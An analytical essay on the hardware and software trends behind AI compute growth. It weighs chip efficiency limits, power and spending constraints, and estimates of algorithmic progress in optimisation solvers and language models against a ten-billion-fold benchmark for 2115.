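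There are signs that hardware growth is slowing. New computing capacity grew sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5 times a year since, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, which may just be a lull between chip generations. According to totals of Epoch AI's quarterly figures, buyers spent $15.5 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2023, $38.5 billion a year later and $60 billion a year after that. Spending grew 2.5 times in the first year, the same rate that Genewein and colleagues give for the last decade, but less than 1.6 times in the second.

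Shortages explain part of this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists the bottlenecks in 2025 as advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use. Three companies make most of that memory. In December 2025, an executive at one of them, Micron, called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years. More factories can fix such a shortage in a few years.

Electricity may be a more lasting problem. Together, AI data centres can already draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at its peak, and a new gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Computation per watt and computation per dollar have been improving at about the same rate, so a tenfold rise in spending on chips still requires roughly a tenfold rise in power supply.

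The money for more hardware will eventually run out. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. At the end of 2025, the world was spending $240 billion a year on AI chips, about 0.2% of its economic output. If that spending grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would equal world output in less than seven years, and even at a factor of 1.56 it would take only fourteen.

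Eventually, spending on chips can grow only as fast as the economy. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, spending would grow by a factor of 14 by 2115. The economy might grow much faster if AI did most of the work, but that already assumes very capable AI.

### How much room is left?

Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient conventional chips could become. They started from the two main ways in which a chip turns electricity into heat, switching transistors and charging the wires between them. The energy of one operation is then

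E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

where Q is the heat from one transistor switch, N the number of switches (and of wires charged) per operation, C the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire and V the voltage. Each quantity got a range. The voltage, for example, could fall to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.1 volts, and an operation could need anywhere from 30 to 3,000 switches.

Combining the ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to about 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction, so the possible improvement ranges from roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

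Room for a 207-fold gain in chip efficiency isn't very much. If efficiency doubles every 2 to 2.7 years, chips will use up that room sometime between about 2038 and 2043. Even room for a 1,000-fold gain would be gone by 2050, 65 years before 2115.

A more basic limit applies to any machine that erases information. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A colder chip would have a lower limit, but cooling it would use up the energy saved. The H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for a 16-bit operation, or 240 million times Landauer's minimum for a single bit. Most of that gap cannot be closed, because an operation erases many bits and a transistor needs 10 to 100 times the minimum to work reliably.

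Reversible computing might avoid Landauer's limit. A reversible machine never erases information, so it could in principle run backwards from its output to its input, and it can recover most of the energy in its circuits instead of losing it as heat. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that classical physics sets no known fundamental minimum on the energy such computations need. It also gives an early commercial example, a 2012 processor design that used 24% less power by recycling some of the energy in its clock signal.

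Reversible circuits have to charge and discharge slowly to save energy, so the same amount of work takes more of them, and their programs have to keep intermediate results that ordinary programs would discard. Buyers would spend less on electricity but more on hardware. Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their estimate and say such chips would require substantial redesign. Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020) lists other candidates, including optical computing, carbon nanotube transistors and stacked circuits, but he presents the list as a brainstorm, not a forecast.

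### Hardware alone until 2115

If price-performance keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 a year until 2115, it would increase by a factor of 1.5^89, or about 5 × 10^15, over those 89 years. The table compares this with the possible gains in energy efficiency over the H100.

| Assumption | Possible gain in operations per joule | Short of 5 × 10^15 by |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 207 | 2 × 10^13 times |
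| Ho and colleagues, high estimate | 1,000 | 5 × 10^12 times |
| Landauer's limit, one bit erased per operation | 2.4 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^7 times |

Price-performance depends on the price of chips and electricity as well as on energy efficiency. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues put the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips became free, the total cost would fall by a factor of 11, and a 207-fold gain in efficiency would divide the remaining electricity cost by 207. Together these would improve price-performance about 2,300-fold, which growth of 1.5 times a year would reach in 19 years, in the early 2040s. Electricity at a tenth of the price would delay that by less than six years. Zhang calls electricity the biggest single cost of a data centre, and if he is right, there is less to gain from cheap chips and the limit is closer.

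Physics doesn't forbid a gain of 5 × 10^15. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a kilogram of matter could perform at most 10^51 operations a second, about 40 orders of magnitude more than computers could when Lloyd made it. But nobody knows how to build such a machine, so a forecast can't count on one.

Developers can also use more electricity. The world's power stations produce about 3,500 gigawatts on average, perhaps 100 times what AI can draw now. If AI had all of it, and chips became 207 times as efficient, total computation would grow about 20,000-fold. If the electricity supply also grew by 2.3% a year, a rate Vinding takes from the physicist Tom Murphy, total computation would grow about 160,000-fold by 2115. For comparison, the training compute of frontier models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

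This is far below the earlier benchmark of a ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Superintelligence might need much less, but hardware alone will be enough only if a factor of about 100,000 suffices or if something far better replaces the conventional chip. Such a replacement is hard to dismiss over 89 years, since Bell Labs built the first transistor only 79 years ago. Without one, the rest of the increase has to come from software.

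## How fast has software improved compared with hardware?

Software for training AI models has probably improved much faster than the chips that run it. By most estimates, developers need several times less compute each year to get the same result, while a dollar buys only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computation as it did the year before. But the estimates for AI are very uncertain, and in older fields of computing, where progress is easier to measure, software and hardware have improved at more similar rates.

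### Old programs against new ones

The classic example is linear programming, which finds the best plan when all the costs and limits are simple sums. A factory might use it to find the cheapest way to fill its orders with the machines and materials it has. In 2010 the US President's science advisers published a comparison by Martin Grötschel, a German mathematician. He found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is about 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

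The gap between 1,000 and 43,000 is much smaller when expressed as an annual rate. Over those fifteen years, algorithms improved by a factor of about 2 a year and processors by about 1.6. For every doubling in speed that came from processors, about one and a half came from algorithms. The example also covers only one problem, and famous examples of progress are rarely typical.

Hernandez and Brown describe a broader test with 1,892 mixed-integer problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of machines a factory buys. The test compares successive releases of two commercial programs, CPLEX and Gurobi, on the same hardware. The programs' speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. If anything, this is an underestimate, because the test stopped any search that ran too long, which made the early programs look better than they were. But Hernandez and Brown say they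 know of no related field with a larger measured gain over the period, so this is close to a best case.

Hardware improved about as fast as software even in this best case. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a 780,000-fold gain from mixed-integer software between 1991 and 2015 and a 570,000-fold gain from hardware between 1993 and 2015. Both gains work out to about 1.8 times per year. The hardware figure is close to the increase in speed of the world's fastest supercomputer over those years, so it probably reflects bigger machines as well as better processors.

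Progress in linear programming then slowed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study that compared programs from about 2001 with programs from 2020. Better algorithms had made linear programming 9 times faster and mixed-integer programming 50 times faster, while hardware had become 20 times faster. For linear programming, this is about 12% a year, less than the 17% from hardware. These averages miss some progress, because new programs can solve many problems that the old ones couldn't finish. In one recent set, 62% of the problems went from taking more than 24 hours to taking an average of 104 seconds. Still, software for linear programming, the classic example, went from doubling in speed every year to doubling every six years, so extending a software trend to 2115 is risky.

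*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared software and hardware more directly. It tested programs that check whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, running modern programs on 20-year-old computers and 20-year-old programs on modern computers. The two pairings solved a similar number of problems, so software had mattered at least as much as hardware. The two effects can't be completely separated, since programmers design some algorithms around the features of new chips.

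Two surveys suggest that software has often improved about as fast as hardware, but not usually faster. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) compares the gains from better algorithms with those from faster hardware in logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning problems such as linear programming, and machine learning. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

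*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers more than 100 families of algorithms. A family is every known method for one task, such as sorting a list. Sherry and Thompson calculated how many steps each method needs in theory for the same size of input. For inputs of a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware. Many of the others had hardly improved.

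The same software improvement can look small or very large depending on the size of the input used to test it. A simple way to sort n items takes about n² steps, and a good one takes about n × log₂ n. The better method needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items, and about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

Sherry and Thompson also found that progress has slowed. In the 1970s researchers discovered 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of existing ones, and both rates fell in later decades. Some algorithms may already be as good as mathematics allows, and researchers may have found the easy improvements first.

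### What about Wirth's law?

People who have waited for a word processor to open may doubt that software improves. Wirth's law, named after the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, is the claim that software slows down more quickly than hardware speeds up. In a 1995 essay, Wirth complained that text editors, compilers and operating systems had once fitted into a few thousand bytes of memory and now needed millions.

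Wirth's law describes a lot of everyday software fairly well, but it doesn't contradict the comparisons above. Those comparisons hold the task fixed, while the makers of office programs keep adding to what their programs do. These companies also have little reason to save computation, because their customers pay for the computers and programmers' time is expensive. AI developers pay for their own computation, which is one of their largest costs, so they have a strong reason to use less of it for the same result.

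### From image recognition to a general method

AI progress is harder to measure because a model usually gets only some of the answers right, so a researcher has to decide which level of performance to hold fixed.

Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular neural network designs and compared how much computation it took to train each one to the accuracy that AlexNet reached in 2012. The computation needed had fallen 25-fold by 2018 and 44-fold by 2019. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months, or grown by a factor of 1.7 a year. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have given only an 11-fold improvement over those seven years.

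Choosing a different level of accuracy would have changed the answer. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an old design can reach a low level of accuracy with a little more compute, so newer designs seem to add little. At a high level, the old design might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so newer designs seem to deserve nearly all the credit.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu avoided this choice in 2022 by fitting a single formula to image classifiers of many sizes and dates. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5 times a year. Tadepalli gives their 95% confidence interval as 4 to 25 months, or 8 to 1.4 times a year. At the slow end of that interval, software improves only slightly faster than the price-performance of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu credited algorithms with 25–70% of the improvement in performance,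 compute with 30–55% and larger datasets with 10–30%.

Researchers now use the same approach for language models, since nobody wants to spend millions of dollars retraining old ones just to compare them. The steps are roughly these:

1. Give each model a performance score, and find out how much compute its developers used and when they released it.
2. Estimate how much the score rises with compute when the software stays the same.
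3. Subtract that from the improvement that actually happened. What remains is software progress.
4. Work out how much less compute would reach the same score a year later.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has the simplest version. Its scores combine the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests, and a hard test counts for more than an easy one. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula is

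C = k × ln F + b

where C is the score, F the training compute, k the benefit from more compute and b the quality of the software. To estimate k, Ho, Denain and their colleagues compared Llama models, which Meta had trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. They got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year.

Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model. A year later, better software has added 0.297 to b, so another developer can reach the same score with k × ln F lower by 0.297. ln F can then fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77, which divides the compute by e^1.77, or about 5.9, so 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP is now enough. If the second developer used the full 10^25 FLOP instead, the score would be 0.297 higher, which is a little more than a quarter of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

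This matters for whether AI could keep improving through software alone. The best models' scores have risen by about 0.55 a year, so on these numbers more than half of the improvement would have happened with no growth in training compute. But the calculation assumes that a software improvement helps small and large training runs equally, and the estimate of k is weak. It comes from three generations of Llama, with four models in each. Separately, the generations imply gains of 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. The highest figures come from Llama 3.1, which the paper treats with some suspicion but doesn't exclude.

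### The longest record

Ho and Besiroglu's 2024 study covers a longer period with an older kind of score. It uses 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measures how badly each one predicts the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles and an old collection of news stories. This prediction error, L, depends on the model's size and the amount of training text:

L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−at) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−bt)

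N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, and t is the number of years since a starting date. The other letters are constants that Ho and colleagues estimate from the data. Here b is a rate of progress, unlike in the Rosetta Stone paper. The two exponential terms make the error shrink each year even if N and D stay the same, as if the model and its training text had grown.

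They converted this into a saving in compute using the rule that training takes about 6 × N × D operations. An improvement equivalent to doubling both the parameters and the text is therefore equivalent to quadrupling the compute. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, and probably by between 1.8 and 6.3. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that fitted best gave a similar result, though with a wider interval.

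Their trend implies that better software was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute from 2014 to 2023. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold, so they attribute more of the progress to compute. Most of that growth in compute came from spending more money. At the long-run rate of about 1.3 times a year, the price-performance of AI chips improved only about 11-fold in those nine years. Software therefore improved far more than chips did, and spending grew even more than software improved.

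The figure of 22,000 deserves some doubt. Ho and colleagues report never observing a gain of even 10,000 in their data. The figure comes from compounding a yearly rate, and some of the improvements behind it may help only at certain sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also finds that some of the largest gains grow with the scale of training.

The transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all current language models, explains some of the progress but not most of it. Ho and colleagues estimate that switching to it from earlier designs was equivalent to having about 7 times as much compute, with an interval of 3 to 46. That is nearly two years of progress, or about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. Progress looks much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference is usually small when the period is split at other years. Ho and colleagues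 conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they could easily have missed a modest one.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives software a smaller role. It finds that improvements shared among developers made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period it covers, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. The 7.5-fold figure leaves out improvements that companies keep secret, which could be large, since the compute needed for a given capability differs by a factor of up to 61 between developers.

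### Catching up, moving ahead and cutting the price

The highest estimate for language models comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each level of capability, Scher picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least training compute so far, and drew a line through them to see how fast the compute needed fell. The median line fell 16-fold a year. When he gave more weight to the levels he trusted most, the average was 60-fold.

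Scher measured how little compute a developer needs to match an existing result, which is easier than achieving something new. One reason is that a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the compute for the small model, but the small model couldn't exist without the large one. Distillation can't produce the first superintelligence, because it needs an existing one to learn from.

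The method is also sensitive to chance. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, efficiency would grow by 5^12, or 244 million times. That figure is absurd, and using the median protects against such cases, but it shows that a trend line through a few models is weak evidence. Scher expected a gain of about 20 times over the following year, lower than his main result, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200 times.

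Businesses that use AI care more about the cost of running a finished model than the cost of training it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the price of getting a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best value, that price fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

Cheaper chips and stronger competition explain part of that drop. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, because their sellers can't charge much above cost. The price of these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science test. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware left a software gain of 3.2 times a year. They got 1.43 by assuming that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the finding they cite is that performance per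 dollar improves by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives a software gain of about 3.5 times a year, so the mistake makes little difference.

The choice of models affects the estimate much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every downloadable model instead of only those that offered the best value, the estimate for the science test fell to 0.85 times a year, which would mean that software got worse. They reasonably argue that developers of the other models had other goals, such as speed, but this means that "3 times a year" describes the best-value models, not the typical one. For programming, they had too few models to rule out zero progress.

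They also found a pattern much like Wirth's law. Any fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper, but developers spend the savings on better results. The cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and produce much longer chains of reasoning.

| Estimate | What takes less compute or money | Models from | Gain per year | Range |
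|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training a model to predict text equally well | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training a leading model to the same overall score | Up to 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Matching a score that another model has reached | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (forecast) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model with the same science score | 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |

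Some of these numbers are close together, which can make them look more reliable than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares Ho and Besiroglu's result, *The Price of Progress*, and a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about a fourfold improvement a year. All three imply that costs halve every six to eight months. But Ho and Besiroglu's result is about training models, while *The Price of Progress* is about running finished ones. A technique can improve one without the other, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

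For the argument about 2115, the most relevant measure is how much better the best model gets when compute stays the same. Only the Rosetta Stone paper comes close to measuring this, and its range is very wide. A co-author of both that paper and the 2024 study wrote Epoch AI's overview, which gives a best guess of a tenfold improvement a year for all of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The overview calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

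One simple check is to compare two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which were released about five years apart and took about the same amount of compute to train. The newer one does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses the usual relationship between compute and scores on that test to estimate a software gain of 2 to 5 times a year. This is only one pair of models, but the comparison needs no formula for how software improves over time.

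The overview also gives a reason to doubt that algorithms alone can explain such rapid progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two designs are fairly similar. Much of the difference may come from better training data, since developers now filter their text heavily and use models to write more of it. Better data still counts as software progress, but it is quite different from the discoveries that sped up linear programming.

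### Are the estimates biased?

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a serious problem with fitting formulas to existing models. The 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good software in any given year, but some have better software than others, which affects how much data and compute they choose to use.

Suppose two companies compete to release the best model. One has much better software and can win with a modest amount of training text, so it has no reason to use more. The other needs a huge amount just to keep up. A researcher who compares their models without seeing the difference in software will find that far more text brought little benefit, and will underestimate how much data helps. Since models have clearly improved over the years, the researcher will then credit better software with gains that came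 from more data.

The bias could also go the other way. If the companies with the most data also have the best software, researchers will overestimate the value of data and underestimate software progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of software progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when companies with better software had less data, and 16.5% when they had more. The exact numbers depend on how much companies differ, and he says not to take them too seriously.

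Some experiments suggest that the published rate is too high. When researchers kept the software the same and varied only the data, they found that β, which measures how much adding data helps, was about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast.

If the whole rate is nine times too high, a gain of 2.7 times a year becomes 12% a year, and software would have improved more slowly than chips. Over the 89 years to 2115, it would improve by a factor of about 18,000, far short of the ten-billion-fold benchmark from earlier. The weak reading of the argument would be hard to defend even if progress never slowed.

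But the true rate is probably not that low. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their data. The Rosetta Stone paper avoids part of the problem by estimating the benefit of compute within families of models that share the same software, and it still gets about 6 times a year. Epoch AI lists another estimate, made in 2025 by Whitfill and two colleagues, of 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. Better experiments at a large scale could settle the matter, but until someone runs them, the low rate remains possible.

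### Software and hardware over the same years

The table below compares software with hardware over periods that match as closely as the data allow. The last column shows how many times software doubled for each doubling in hardware. Hardware means computer speed in the first four rows and price-performance in the rest, which is more relevant to AI developers.

In the older fields, software and hardware have improved at roughly the same rate. In AI, software efficiency has doubled about two to seven times as often as hardware performance. AI is a younger field, so its researchers may still be finding the easy improvements, and its figures include gains from better data. If AI software follows the same path as linear programming, its progress will slow as the field ages. Even much slower progress could multiply effective compute ten-billion-fold by 2115, since that requires growth of only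 30% a year. But both linear programming and mixed-integer software have improved more slowly than that since 2001.

| Task and period | Software gain per year | Hardware gain per year | Software doublings per hardware doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, one problem, 1988–2003 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 |
| Mixed-integer programming, 1991–2015 (hardware from 1993) | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 0.9 |
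| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 1.12 times | 1.17 times | 0.7 |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | 1.23 times | 1.17 times | 1.3 |
| Training image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.9 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 |
| Matching earlier language models, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 1.5 times | 7.0 |
| Running language models, 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.4 times | 3.3 |

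## Does software progress depend on growing hardware?

AI software has improved faster than chips, but developers also bought far more chips over the same years, so we can't tell how much software would have improved without the extra hardware. If the software gains came from having more hardware, they will slow when hardware growth slows, and the argument for superintelligence by 2115 will lose its main support.

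Some of the gains did depend on growing hardware. Certain innovations help mainly in very large training runs, developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, and researchers need compute to test their ideas. If compute stopped growing, software progress would probably slow a lot, though it wouldn't stop at once. How much it slowed would depend largely on whether extra researchers could make up for missing experiments, which nobody has measured well.

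### Gains that grow with scale

The best evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT study that rebuilt small versions of language models from across a decade. Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. A Transformer looks at all the words in a passage together and learns which are relevant to each other.

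The team began with ablations, experiments that replace one modern component with an older one and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same prediction error. On a model with 3.6 million parameters, most of the differences were small. A better way of marking each word's position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer formula for the artificial neurons reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The largest single reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range.

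These gains also didn't multiply. If they had, switching from an LSTM to a modern Transformer would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 21.7, but the actual factor was 7.9. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the other parts don't fit the engine, so the comparison would give better engines too much of the credit for a century of progress.

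Then the team trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. In both cases the error fell with training compute C according to

error = 1.9 + c × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid and c is a constant for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two numbers look close, but they imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4 times whenever its training compute grows tenfold. To reach an error of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much, and at the compute levels of 2017 it would have needed about 77 times as much. The smaller improvements since 2017 showed almost no such pattern. A Transformer with four of its components changed back to older versions had an exponent of 0.089.

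Compute-optimal training, which means dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and training text in the best proportion, also helps more at larger scales. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in compute into a bigger model, but in 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. The MIT team calculated the resulting gain from published formulas rather than measuring it. They also assumed that developers had followed the earlier advice, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

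Extended to the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the results add up as follows.

| Improvement | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| Compute-optimal training | 3.7 times |
| Everything else the team counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The move to Transformers makes up 72% of the total, measured logarithmically. Ho and Besiroglu (2024) estimated a much smaller gain from it, about sevenfold, but they treated the gain as the same at every scale.

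The total is less than a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies. The missing factor of 6.5 could come from better training data or from many small improvements that the MIT team didn't test. It could also come from the extrapolation. The team's largest model took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the figures for 2023 extend the measured lines to about 65,000 times that much compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes the older estimate.

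If the team is broadly right, one very good idea became more valuable as developers bought more chips, and earlier studies mistook this for a steady flow of new ideas. The measured pace of progress then depends on the baseline. The team considered a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because the team counts the mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain.

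Software progress looks slow at small scale. For training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, the team finds that a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. Moore's law gives a factor of 32 in a decade, so by this comparison hardware improved more than software. But the gap is small enough that other reasonable choices could reverse the result. The price-performance of AI chips, at its long-run rate of about 1.3 times a year, improves by a factor of only 14 in a decade. The factor of 20 also leaves out better data and better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces for a model. Using rough published estimates for both, the team gets a factor of about 76, at an even smaller scale. On any of these figures, software and hardware improved at fairly similar rates, much as they did in linear programming.

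The MIT paper may understate how much software progress depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies of the mixture of experts, which found gains of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. The sizes differ, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute. Forethought also suspects, though nobody has measured it cleanly, that reinforcement learning works badly on models below a certain size. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding correct answers, so the model has to get some right before there is anything to reward.

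Still, if compute stopped growing, developers would keep the large computers they already have. They would also keep the full benefit of the Transformer at today's scale, and a new invention of the same kind would help at that scale immediately. But they would lose the extra benefit that old inventions bring each time compute grows.

Forethought argues that this could make future progress at constant compute either slower or faster than people used to expect. It could be slower because past progress at constant compute was slower than it looked. It could be faster because each increase in compute may make new kinds of improvement possible, and researchers have had little time to look for the ones that work only at today's scale. We can't tell from past progress whether there are many of these or few. The reason to expect slower progress has data behind it and probably deserves more weight.

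### Small models with large teachers

Some of the fastest measured progress comes from distillation, which depends more directly on large models. DistilBERT took 3% as much training compute as BERT, but training both takes 103% as much as training BERT alone, so a developer who had to train both would save no training compute. If a hundred such models were distilled from one BERT, each would take 4%, including its share of BERT's training. Distillation therefore saves compute for people who repeat a result that a large training run has already achieved.

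Distillation may explain a good part of the fall in the price of running a model with a given test score, as well as Scher's catch-up figures. It affects estimates for the best models less, because the best model usually has no better one to learn from. However, a company could train a large model privately and release only a smaller model distilled from it.

If hardware stopped growing, the large models would still exist, and small ones could keep catching up with them. That would make AI cheaper to run and free some chips for other work. But the gains would shrink as the small models approached the large ones in performance.

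### How much compute does an idea need?

Researchers also need compute to find improvements. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute went into the papers that introduced them. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half on eight H100 chips. A quarter took hardly any compute because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though some of these need many chips to test.

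The Transformer, the innovation whose benefits grew most with scale, took very little compute to discover. The experiments in the paper that introduced it used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and a single H100 at full speed could repeat them in eleven hours.

These figures understate the computation researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies keep secret. The computation behind a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than price-performance. If that growth continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP, excluding innovations that need almost no computation.

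AI companies behave as though experiments matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on the final training of its models and 90% on experiments. Other estimates find similar shares at Chinese companies. These companies probably wouldn't spend so much on experiments if testing good ideas took little compute.

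But researchers may use more compute partly because they have more. Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, they would run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner and look for innovations that need less of it. This would help, but researchers limited to small tests may overlook an innovation as important as the Transformer, because an innovation that works well only at large scale looks modest in a small test. Companies also couldn't gain much by moving chips from final training runs to experiments. If experiments already use 90% of the chips, moving the rest would increase the compute for experiments by only a ninth.

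The existing chips would also remain available for experiments, as long as somebody replaced the ones that wore out. At full speed, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre, which has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could run an experiment of 10^24 operations in about eleven minutes, or about 47,000 a year. Even at 40% of full speed, with 99 out of 100 experiments failing, nearly 200 a year would succeed. A lack of chips alone wouldn't end the search for better algorithms, though the next improvement might need much larger experiments than the last.

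### Can more researchers replace more chips?

Economists would approach this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research effort at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%.

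When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, extra researchers add less and less, and research effort can never rise above a certain ceiling. At 1 or above there is no ceiling, so a company with enough researchers could make up for any shortage of compute. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

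To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. It rose a great deal, and they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that researchers and compute can easily substitute for each other.

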